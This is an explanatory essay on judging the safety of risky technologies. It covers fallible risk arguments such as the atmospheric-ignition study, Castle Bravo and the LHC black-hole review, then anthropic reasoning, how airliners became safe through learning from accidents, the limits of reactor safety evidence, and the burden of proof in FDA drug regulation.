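Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They also considered whether steam from a heated ocean could add enough hydrogen to keep a reaction going. Even so, they recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their conclusion held, and much larger bombs have since exploded without igniting the air.

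Another calculation failed on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, the energy of six million tons of TNT, and got 15. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would contribute to the explosion. The rest was lithium-7, a slightly heavier form. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that they expected lithium-7 to be inert, but it turned into tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum, and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

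Outstanding physicists made both calculations, knowing that mistakes could be deadly. One difference is that the 1946 report used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so its conclusion could hold despite many errors, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo wanted an accurate prediction. But pessimistic assumptions protect only against errors in the reactions that a calculation includes, and the Castle Bravo designers had left out the most important one.

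### A formula for fallible arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this problem. Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the argument for its being unlikely is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report provides only P(X|A), the chance of disaster given that its own argument is sound.

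Suppose a report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it. Even if the report concluded that the disaster was impossible, the one-in-a-million risk from a flawed argument would remain.

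A mistake might also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it could be too low by far more. Allowing for such mistakes makes little difference to an estimated risk of 10%.

### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was an error of model, because physicists understood the general theory but left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory in the nineteenth century when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity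 heats the Earth from within. Rechecking the calculations catches only the first kind of error, just as proving that a program meets its specification does not reveal a mistake in the specification.

Engineers can also be wrong when their beliefs fit all the evidence they have. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls the resulting failures epistemic accidents. Boeing's engineers divided the skin of the 737 into small panels with reinforcing straps, so that any tear would open a single flap and let the air out harmlessly. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore off at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Corrosion and metal fatigue had weakened the skin so that the straps failed to contain the tear. Downer expects such accidents mainly in highly innovative designs, where engineers have the least experience to correct their beliefs.

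To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about one in 16,000 papers in a large medical database, but a statistical model suggested the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true flaw rate should be higher. They also looked at hospitals, where staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. They thought risk analysts were probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and considered one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

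Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One study of a collider in New York State put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

These rates are only loosely relevant to particle physics, and many errors leave an argument's conclusion intact. But expert review can miss simple mistakes. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider burst during a test because its designers had neglected a basic balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed the mistake (Johnson 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*).

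### The safety of the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together. Before the collider started in 2008, critics feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. Other proposed dangers were strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, and a bubble of a different kind of vacuum that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

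Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argue in the official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, that cosmic rays have already caused collisions like those in the LHC many times without destroying the Earth or the Sun. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, and more than 3 × 10^22 of them have had at least the energy needed to match an LHC collision. That is equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes, and the Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion.

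The comparison has a weakness. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so a black hole they created might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, deal with this in three stages. They first give reasons to expect a tiny black hole to vanish almost instantly through Hawking radiation, the emission of particles. Nobody has observed this radiation, so they next suppose that it does not happen. Most such black holes would start with an electric charge, which would slow even the fast ones and stop them inside the Earth or the Sun. If these were dangerous, the ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed both long ago. A dangerous black hole would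 therefore have to last and lose its charge. But losing charge depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so if that physics is wrong, the black hole should keep its charge.

Giddings and Mangano finally suppose that lasting, uncharged black holes exist anyway. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity over very short distances. If this effect extends less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was in danger. If it extends more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged ones. Yet astronomers see such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Where they were unsure, Giddings and Mangano assumed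 the fastest growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars.

Having several arguments helps because all of them must fail before the conclusion loses its support. They protect less well if they share a weakness, and these three partly do, because the same two physicists developed them and the last two both rely on cosmic rays. But each argument assumes that the previous one has failed, so they protect much better than three arguments that all depend on Hawking radiation.

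The safety argument had changed several times before it reached this form. According to Johnson, physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might. A CERN report in 2003 relied on Hawking radiation, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned the new work. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. Ellis later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always answered the new worry. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, notes that the review was more confident than the research behind it. Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk, while the review found "no conceivable danger".

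This history is consistent with honest researchers correcting their mistakes, but also with advocates replacing flawed arguments for a conclusion they had already settled on. It suggests that any one of these arguments had far more than a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. But a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, since neither the mistake of 1999 nor the doubts of 2004 made black holes any more dangerous.

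To apply their formula, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below about 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified such a low figure and that the review should not be the final word.

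### Guessing the risk behind an unknown error

That last figure is the hardest part of the formula to defend, because it requires estimating the consequences of a mistake that nobody has found. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what the figure should be. One approach is to estimate the risk from the remaining evidence, without the safety argument. Even if the LHC review contained a mistake, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that last and grow fast enough to matter. A figure well below 0.15% therefore seems reasonable, although nobody can calculate it.

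The total depends heavily on this guess. In the earlier example, changing the risk given a flaw from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total from about one in a million to two in a billion. We therefore cannot use the formula to estimate how dangerous the LHC was. It is more useful for showing when refining a calculation further is pointless and effort should go into checking it. Johnson adds that the LHC itself might provide some of the missing knowledge, such as whether Hawking radiation exists.

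Rough guesses are still sometimes necessary. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger accident, and points out that those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Someone still had to choose between launching and waiting, which meant judging the risk from the evidence available.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method still allows everyday acts, such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that they will not somehow end the world. *Not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out, much as they do for Hansson's bridge between Sweden and Denmark. The stakes matter too, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is hardly worth studying, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

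This reply works for pencils because nobody has suggested how a pencil could destroy the world. Critics of the LHC did describe a mechanism, but anyone can invent one, and the formula doesn't set how plausible a mechanism must be before people take it seriously. Scientists have to judge that, and whether to stop an activity while they do is a question about precaution.

Some estimates of tiny probabilities can be trusted, such as the odds of winning a lottery, which are as well understood as those at Hansson's roulette wheel. The odds of a disaster from a new kind of physics are not as well understood.

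Ord and colleagues' own argument may also be flawed. They calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million. To reduce the chance of error, they recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations and try to reach the same result from different theories. They also suggest that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

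### Records that only survivors can read

The LHC has run for years without harming the Earth, but if it had destroyed the planet, nobody would have survived to observe it. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raises the same problem about the Earth's whole history. Even if cosmic disasters destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped so far. Records of ordinary accidents, such as plane crashes, do not have this problem, because other people survive to count them.

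In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) illustrate the effect with a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive one in 50 of the others. Only 9% of the 550 worlds that still had people would have an eruption in their past, so survivors who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If no one could survive an eruption, no world with people would have one in its past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that past frequencies are no guide to the risk of disasters that would certainly cause extinction.

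Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out the 450 worlds where everyone died. Surviving is evidence of living in a safer world. People would survive ten periods in a row about 91% of the time if the eruption had a 1% chance in each period, compared with 0.3% of the time if it had a 50% chance. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the bias, so a long record remains a good guide to the true rate.

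Thomas gives the example of a researcher who studies a diet by seeking out ten people aged 100 who follow it. Finding that none of them died young of a heart attack teaches the researcher nothing about the diet. If ten randomly chosen young people followed the diet and all lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for it. Tegmark and Bostrom treat our survival like the first study, because observers could not have found anything else. Thomas answers that survival is still evidence, just as a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably has a low chance of heads. This is a good reason to reject the claim that we can learn nothing from the record, but a safety argument that rests on survival alone is still weak because it depends on settling this dispute.

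Better evidence comes from objects whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter, and that very old stars still shine. The argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars avoids the problem in the same way. A vacuum bubble is different because it would travel at the speed of light, so we would see no sign of it before it reached us.

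For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Assuming natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

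The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a mistake in this repair. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's age. The calculation works only if a disaster could also prevent a planet from forming. A vacuum bubble could do that but an asteroid could not, so the objection is weakest for vacuum bubbles, where the calculation was most needed.

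Kent also points out that the analysis behind the factor of 1,000 supports only a factor of ten under its most cautious assumptions, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion per year. Kent doubts that even one in a trillion is "reassuringly small", as Tegmark and Bostrom called it. That risk amounts to 0.006 expected deaths a year among the six billion people then alive, but Kent also counts the future generations who would never be born.

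## How airliners became safe without a proof

The safety argument for a collider has to be judged almost entirely on its own merits, because there is no record of past disasters to check it against. Airliners have such a record, and it grows by nearly 40 million flights a year. Tests and calculations can establish little before an aircraft enters service, which makes such a good record hard to explain.

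### The aviation paradox

Before a new airliner may carry passengers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires evidence that each safety-critical system will fail less than once in a billion flight-hours. Given the limits of tests and calculations, it should be impossible to build an aircraft this reliable, or to recognise one in advance. Yet airliners in service have turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted, which Downer calls the aviation paradox.

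A rough check supports this. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the flying time of the world's larger jets in 2025 at 78.3 million hours. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems, and each system failed catastrophically once in a billion hours, about eight such failures would have occurred that year. Boeing lists three fatal accidents, and only one clearly began with a mechanical failure, when an engine came off a UPS cargo aircraft. The list leaves out Air India 171, which crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board, because officials had not yet classified its cause. Even counting that crash, the systems did better on average than the requirement.

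However, confirming the figure for any single system would take three billion hours without a failure, and jets have flown only 1.97 billion hours since 1959, spread across many designs.

Early airliners were far more dangerous than today's. In a book review published by LSE, Downer notes that there were 51 fatal airline accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would be more than 7,000 a year today. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, early in the jet age, and fewer than five ten years later. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025. The latest rate, about 0.18 per million flights, is nearly 200 times lower than the 1959 rate for jets, although IATA also includes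 propeller aircraft.

Figures for a single year are less reliable. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* reports that IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 while the UN's aviation agency counted four, because the two organisations define and select accidents differently. Deaths on board rose to 394, twice the five-year average, most of them in the Air India crash.

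### Small changes to a familiar aircraft

Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that aviation regulators judge a new aircraft's reliability from the performance of earlier ones, although their paperwork suggests they predict it from tests and models. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, then assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones.

The method needs a large body of service experience and designs that change slowly enough for that experience to stay relevant. Airliners meet both conditions. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic aircraft for about 70 years, and they usually let the armed forces try new ideas first. Military aircraft had used composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which replace cables with electronic signals, for decades before airliners relied on them.

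When these two conditions hold, engineers can predict that a new airliner will be about as safe as the last one. To make it safer, they also have to investigate failures and correct the next design. Most lessons from these investigations are very specific, such as how metal cracks around a certain pattern of rivets in salty air, so a radical redesign would make many of them useless.

The Boeing 737, which airlines have flown since the 1960s, has gone through four generations. Boeing counts the crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone on board:

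| Generation of 737 | Fatal losses up to 2025 | Per million departures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| -100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| -300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| -600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

The accident rate fell by about 90% over the first three generations, as we would expect from Downer's account. But pilot training, weather forecasting and air traffic control were also better when the later aircraft flew, so design doesn't explain the whole drop. Manufacturers also give more credit to innovation than Downer does. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* describes the new technology in each generation as a key reason for the falling accident rate. The two views are compatible if manufacturers add new technology gradually to an aircraft they already understand.

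Downer uses Concorde as the test case for a radically new design. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, special alloys and a higher cruising altitude, so experience with ordinary jets was a poor guide. Downer counts about 50,000 flights and one fatal crash for Concorde, and 232 million flights for the 737 over the same 27 years. Both flight counts look wrong. AirDisaster gives Concorde about 80,000 flights and the 737 only 76 million through 2004, and Boeing's accident rates imply about 285 million flights for the 737 in its entire history up to 2025.

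By AirDisaster's counts, Concorde's fatal accident rate was about 20 times that of the 737. This supports Downer only weakly, because a Concorde as safe as a 737 would have had about a 5% chance of a fatal crash in 80,000 flights. People also choose Concorde as an example because it crashed, which further weakens the evidence.

Concorde's small fleet is a better reason to think it was hard to make safe. Only 14 entered service. According to The Independent, each British Airways Concorde averaged 2.33 hours in the air per day, compared with 12.7 for one of the airline's Boeing 777s. Engineers therefore had few flights to learn from, and no other airliner was similar enough to make up for this.

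### What the Comet crashes revealed

The British de Havilland Comet entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner. It flew about twice as high as other airliners, so the difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how carefully the company tested the cabin. Its engineers and the authorities believed that a cabin able to withstand twice its working pressure would not fail from metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. In 1953 the engineers also pressurised a section of cabin repeatedly, and it lasted for 18,000 cycles. They expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 flights.

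On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after only 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely explanation, and engineers modified every part they could imagine being responsible. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet crashed near Naples, after 900 pressurised flights.

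Investigators found that the first fracture in the Elba aircraft was in the roof, beside a small window that covered a radio aerial. It probably began at the edge of a bolt hole. An Italian fishing boat recovered that piece of the roof after the investigators had tested a whole Comet in a tank of water, pumping the pressure up and down to imitate flights. The tested cabin had split at the corner of one of its windows after 3,060 real and simulated flights. This may be the source of the popular story that blames cracks at the sharp corners of square passenger windows, which Downer repeats, as Nielsen did at first.

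The court concluded that the metal around the corners of windows and other openings was under much more stress than the designers had realised. The passenger windows had this weakness, but the break-up near Elba did not start at them. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes later experiments on the problem. The court could give no definite cause for the Naples crash because nobody had been able to salvage the wreckage, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

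The 1953 test had overstated how long the cabin would last, partly because engineers had already put the same section under twice its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal where the stress was highest, which reduced the stress there in later cycles. The section therefore outlasted the cabins of aircraft in service, which had never been under such high pressure. The court did not blame de Havilland, whose methods had been good practice at the time. It recommended that manufacturers measure the stress throughout the cabin, and expected them to need two complete cabins for testing, one under steady pressure and one under repeated loads.

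Engineers learn more from investigating accidents of this kind than from investigating others. Downer contrasts them with Perrow's normal accidents, in which several minor faults combine by chance. The same combination is unlikely to occur again, so engineers learn little from it. But a false belief about metal endangers every aircraft designed on that belief until somebody corrects it. On the Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its roof in 1988, tiny cracks at neighbouring rivet holes had joined into one crack too long for the reinforcing straps to contain. Engineers had thought that inspectors would always find such cracks in time, and other old aircraft could have failed in the same way.

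### Sharing what went wrong

No airline has enough accidents of its own to learn from. At the current rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have a fatal accident about once every 15 years, while the world's airlines together have several a year. Each airline's safety therefore depends on what others learn and are willing to share.

The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it and report the findings. IATA found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met this obligation, with a low of 19% in Africa. A group of former Soviet states had the highest figure, 81%, but their airlines have more than twice the accident rate of those in the Asia-Pacific region, where the figure was 68%. Good reports evidently aren't enough to make a region's own airlines safe, though airlines elsewhere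 can learn from them.

As accidents become rarer, investigators depend more on near misses. Some are obvious, as when a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow in fog in 1989 cleared a hotel by a few feet. Others leave no trace. If an air traffic controller almost confuses two flights, the controller may be the only person who knows. People are unlikely to report their own mistakes if they expect to be punished, so the United States has let pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for honest mistakes that they report promptly.

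Rival airlines also pool their data. In IATA's shared incident database, reports of false satellite navigation signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. An airline that encountered a few of these signals might have mistaken them for equipment faults. IATA also audits airlines, and those that pass had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. Part of that gap is probably due to safer airlines passing more easily.

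Because operators can ignore a published lesson, regulators issue airworthiness directives. These legally require every operator of a type of aircraft to inspect or repair it, even those that have never had the problem. Regulators can also ground the whole fleet. After the Elba crash, the British minister left the Comet's certificate of airworthiness in force, on advice that everything humanly possible had been done, and withdrew it only after the second crash. After a Concorde crashed in 2000, officials withdrew its certificate, and the fleet stayed on the ground for more than a year.

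### The 737 MAX and the missing bolts

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing had added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and on both flights false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive on how pilots should respond but let the MAX keep flying. After the second, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

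The 737 MAX shows how people can misuse a stable design. Boeing and the FAA treated it as a new version of a familiar aircraft, but earlier 737s lacked some of its software, so their record could not show whether that software was safe. According to Downer's *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, the underlying difficulty is that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can never define precisely what counts as light. They depend on the manufacturer's judgement, and a manufacturer saves time and money by calling a change small.

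On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. The bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. Downer finds this accident more ominous than one like Aloha's, because preventing it required no new knowledge.

Downer offers two explanations for aviation's safety. The first is that failure is expensive. Manufacturers put off attractive innovations because even a reputation for unreliability can ruin sales. But fear of punishment was evidently not enough at Boeing, because the MAX crashes cost the company billions of dollars and badly damaged public trust, and less than five years later an aircraft left its factory without those bolts. Downer's second explanation is that safety depends on managers who will pay for precautions that no rule requires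 and no calculation can justify, and that Boeing's managers have become less willing to do so.

Downer acknowledges that three failures are too few to establish this. The MAX's accident rate doesn't settle it either. If the MAX had been exactly as safe as the previous generation, there would have been about a 12% chance of two or more fatal losses in the roughly 7.4 million flights it had made by the end of 2025. Its two fatal losses both came in its first two years, and it has had none since it returned to service.

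The industry's methods for learning worked after each failure. Regulators grounded aircraft, investigators found the causes, and inspectors reportedly found badly bolted panels on other aircraft. The weakness was in Boeing's judgements before the failures. Today's low accident rate offers little reassurance about those judgements, because it partly reflects decisions engineers made decades ago, and the effects of worse decisions may take as long to appear.

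### How a small fleet earns a larger one

Even a modest change to an airliner adds something that has no service record. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain how regulators can reasonably approve new flight software anyway. Let p be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. Then:

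P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving p. If p is 90%, the chance that the software never fails is therefore at least 90%.

That is not very reassuring for a type of aircraft that may make 100 million flights or more. Test flights add little evidence, because there are only about 1,000. But regulators can start by vouching only for the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If none of those fails, their flights become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet will be larger.

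Rushby and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption about q, which lets them calculate how fast a fleet may grow. Suppose p is 90% and the software has made some number of flights without failing. It then has at least a 97% chance of getting through the same number again. This minimum falls to 93% for nine times as many further flights, and to barely above 90% for a jump from 1,000 flights to 100 million. A fleet that doubles its total number of flights at each stage would get from 1,000 to 100 million in 17 stages.

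Staged release means fewer aircraft are flying when a hidden fault is discovered, but it does not make the fault less likely, and passengers on the early flights may still be the ones who discover it. The method also depends on p, which nobody has measured well. Rushby and colleagues presented their model as a hypothesis about how certification already works. They proposed to test it partly by asking regulators how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail.

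The formula also assumes that a faulty system is as likely to fail on its first flight as on its thousandth. This is reasonable for software but wrong for metal fatigue. Comets had flown for almost 25,000 hours by the time of the Naples crash, but each aircraft's early flights were little evidence of what would happen after 1,000 more. For parts that wear out, engineers need a test specimen that ages as a real aircraft would and has always been through many more simulated flights than the oldest aircraft has flown.

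### Why reactors are harder

Aviation became safer by learning from deadly accidents. Boeing counts 645 fatal jet accidents since 1959, with more than 30,000 deaths on board. The industry could learn this way because each accident was limited in scale and its lessons could be applied to thousands of similar aircraft. Learning from accidents works badly for a technology with few units or fast-changing designs, and it fails completely if the first accident is too large to recover from.

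Downer argues that nuclear reactors have too little operating experience to show that they are as safe as claimed. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, or 175 million hours, which airliners now fly in little more than two years. Even if no reactor had ever melted down, that record would support only a claim of less than one meltdown in about 6,700 reactor-years, whereas the designers of some recent reactors claim less than one in a million reactor-years.

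Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, while others use boiling water, heavy water or gas, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, many experts stressed that reactors elsewhere were different. Downer points out that if an accident in one design is weak evidence about another, then so are years of safe operation. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, while aviation regulators only appear to. Downer infers from this that reactors are probably less reliable than their designers calculate.

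Nuclear engineers reply that they learn from more than meltdowns. Plants of different designs use similar pumps, valves and generators. These parts fail often enough for operators to learn from the failures, and operators share reports of them. A country can also build the same design many times, as France did. When the French operator EDF found cracks in the pipes of one reactor in 2021, it shut down similar reactors to check them, much as an aviation regulator would ground a fleet. Engineers add that a meltdown need not be a catastrophe, since the building around the reactor at Three Mile Island kept in most of the radioactive material.

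This reply is convincing for faults that first appear as small failures. It is weaker for rare events that disable many parts at once, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, because years of records on individual generators would not have revealed that danger. Building many identical reactors also means that any design flaw is in all of them.

*Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems that control nuclear weapons. For reactors, Downer recommends planning for serious accidents instead of treating them as too unlikely to consider. That would mean preparing to evacuate people after a full meltdown as well as a small leak, and reconsidering whether to build several reactors on one site. When the first reactor at Fukushima melted down, an explosion there damaged equipment that workers were setting up to cool the neighboring reactors. Engineers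 who trust their calculations could accept both proposals.

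## Who has to show that a technology is safe

The owner of a nuclear reactor must supply evidence of its safety to get a licence before starting it up. Makers of many other products may start selling them right away, and a regulator who wants to stop the sale must show that the product is dangerous. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who prevails if it is lacking. Nobody can prove a complex technology absolutely safe, and proving one dangerous can take decades, so the burden of proof often determines whether people may use the technology.

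### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a product that turns out to be harmful, or block one that would have done more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 new products await a decision, and tests show whether 400 of them are harmful. Of the other 600, 540 are beneficial and 60 are harmful, but nobody knows which. If makers have to show that a product is safe, all 600 stay off the market. If the regulator has to show that a product is harmful, all 600 go on sale. Blocking all 600 is better only if the average harmful product does more than nine times as much damage as the average beneficial one does good.

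Moving the burden of proof reduces one error but increases the other, while better evidence reduces both. Who bears the burden also affects how much evidence there is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that companies have a reason to study their products if they must show them to be safe. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to study it. Putting the burden on makers might therefore shrink the group of 600 doubtful products. But some companies would abandon good products because they could not afford the tests.

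The amount of evidence required matters as much as who has to supply it. No company could prove absolutely that its product is safe, but a dangerous product might easily pass one short test on rats.

Approving a bad product is also a more visible error than blocking a good one. An article from the Cato Institute, which favours less regulation, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocks or delays good products far more often than it approves bad ones, because only the bad approvals cause a public outcry. People who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it would have saved them. This difference in visibility gives officials a motive to be too strict, but it doesn't show how often they are.

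In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to calculate the right balance from the harm that each disease causes. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. An earlier version of the paper found this too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, and put the best threshold at 27.9%. For less deadly conditions, such as prostate cancer, even 2.5% was too lenient.

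### Drugs need evidence before sale

The first U.S. federal drug law, passed in 1906, put the burden of proof on the government. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a court case over Banbar, a horsetail weed extract promoted as a diabetes treatment. The government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it. But to prove fraud, officials had to show that the seller knew the product was worthless, and the jury sided with the seller.

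Congress moved the burden of proof to drug manufacturers in 1938, after a medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed 107 people, many of them children. Manufacturers now had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not act on their application within 60 days.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, tested this system. The FDA cites an estimate that it caused deformities in more than 10,000 children born in 46 countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it for the American market because the company's safety evidence consisted more of anecdotes than clinical data. But the company had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links it to 17 births of deformed infants in the United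 States.

Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the 1938 law, which treated a drug as approved if the FDA did not act. In October 1962, in response to the disaster, Congress passed amendments that made companies wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The amendments also required companies to provide evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and to obtain informed consent from the people they tested it on.

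For decades the FDA took this to mean at least two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, its chance of passing two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), who then helped to lead the agency, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that it would normally ask for one trial plus supporting evidence, such as data on related drugs. The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported that about 60% of the first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already relied on a single study. Most of those drugs were for rare or deadly diseases, so the new default matters mainly for common ones. An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* warned that, for conditions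 such as diabetes, even one large trial might not reveal all the risks.

Drug trials are too small to find rare side effects, so the maker's obligations continue after approval. Companies must report serious side effects, and regulators often require further studies. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of 110 new drugs approved by the FDA from 2009 to 2012 came with such a requirement.

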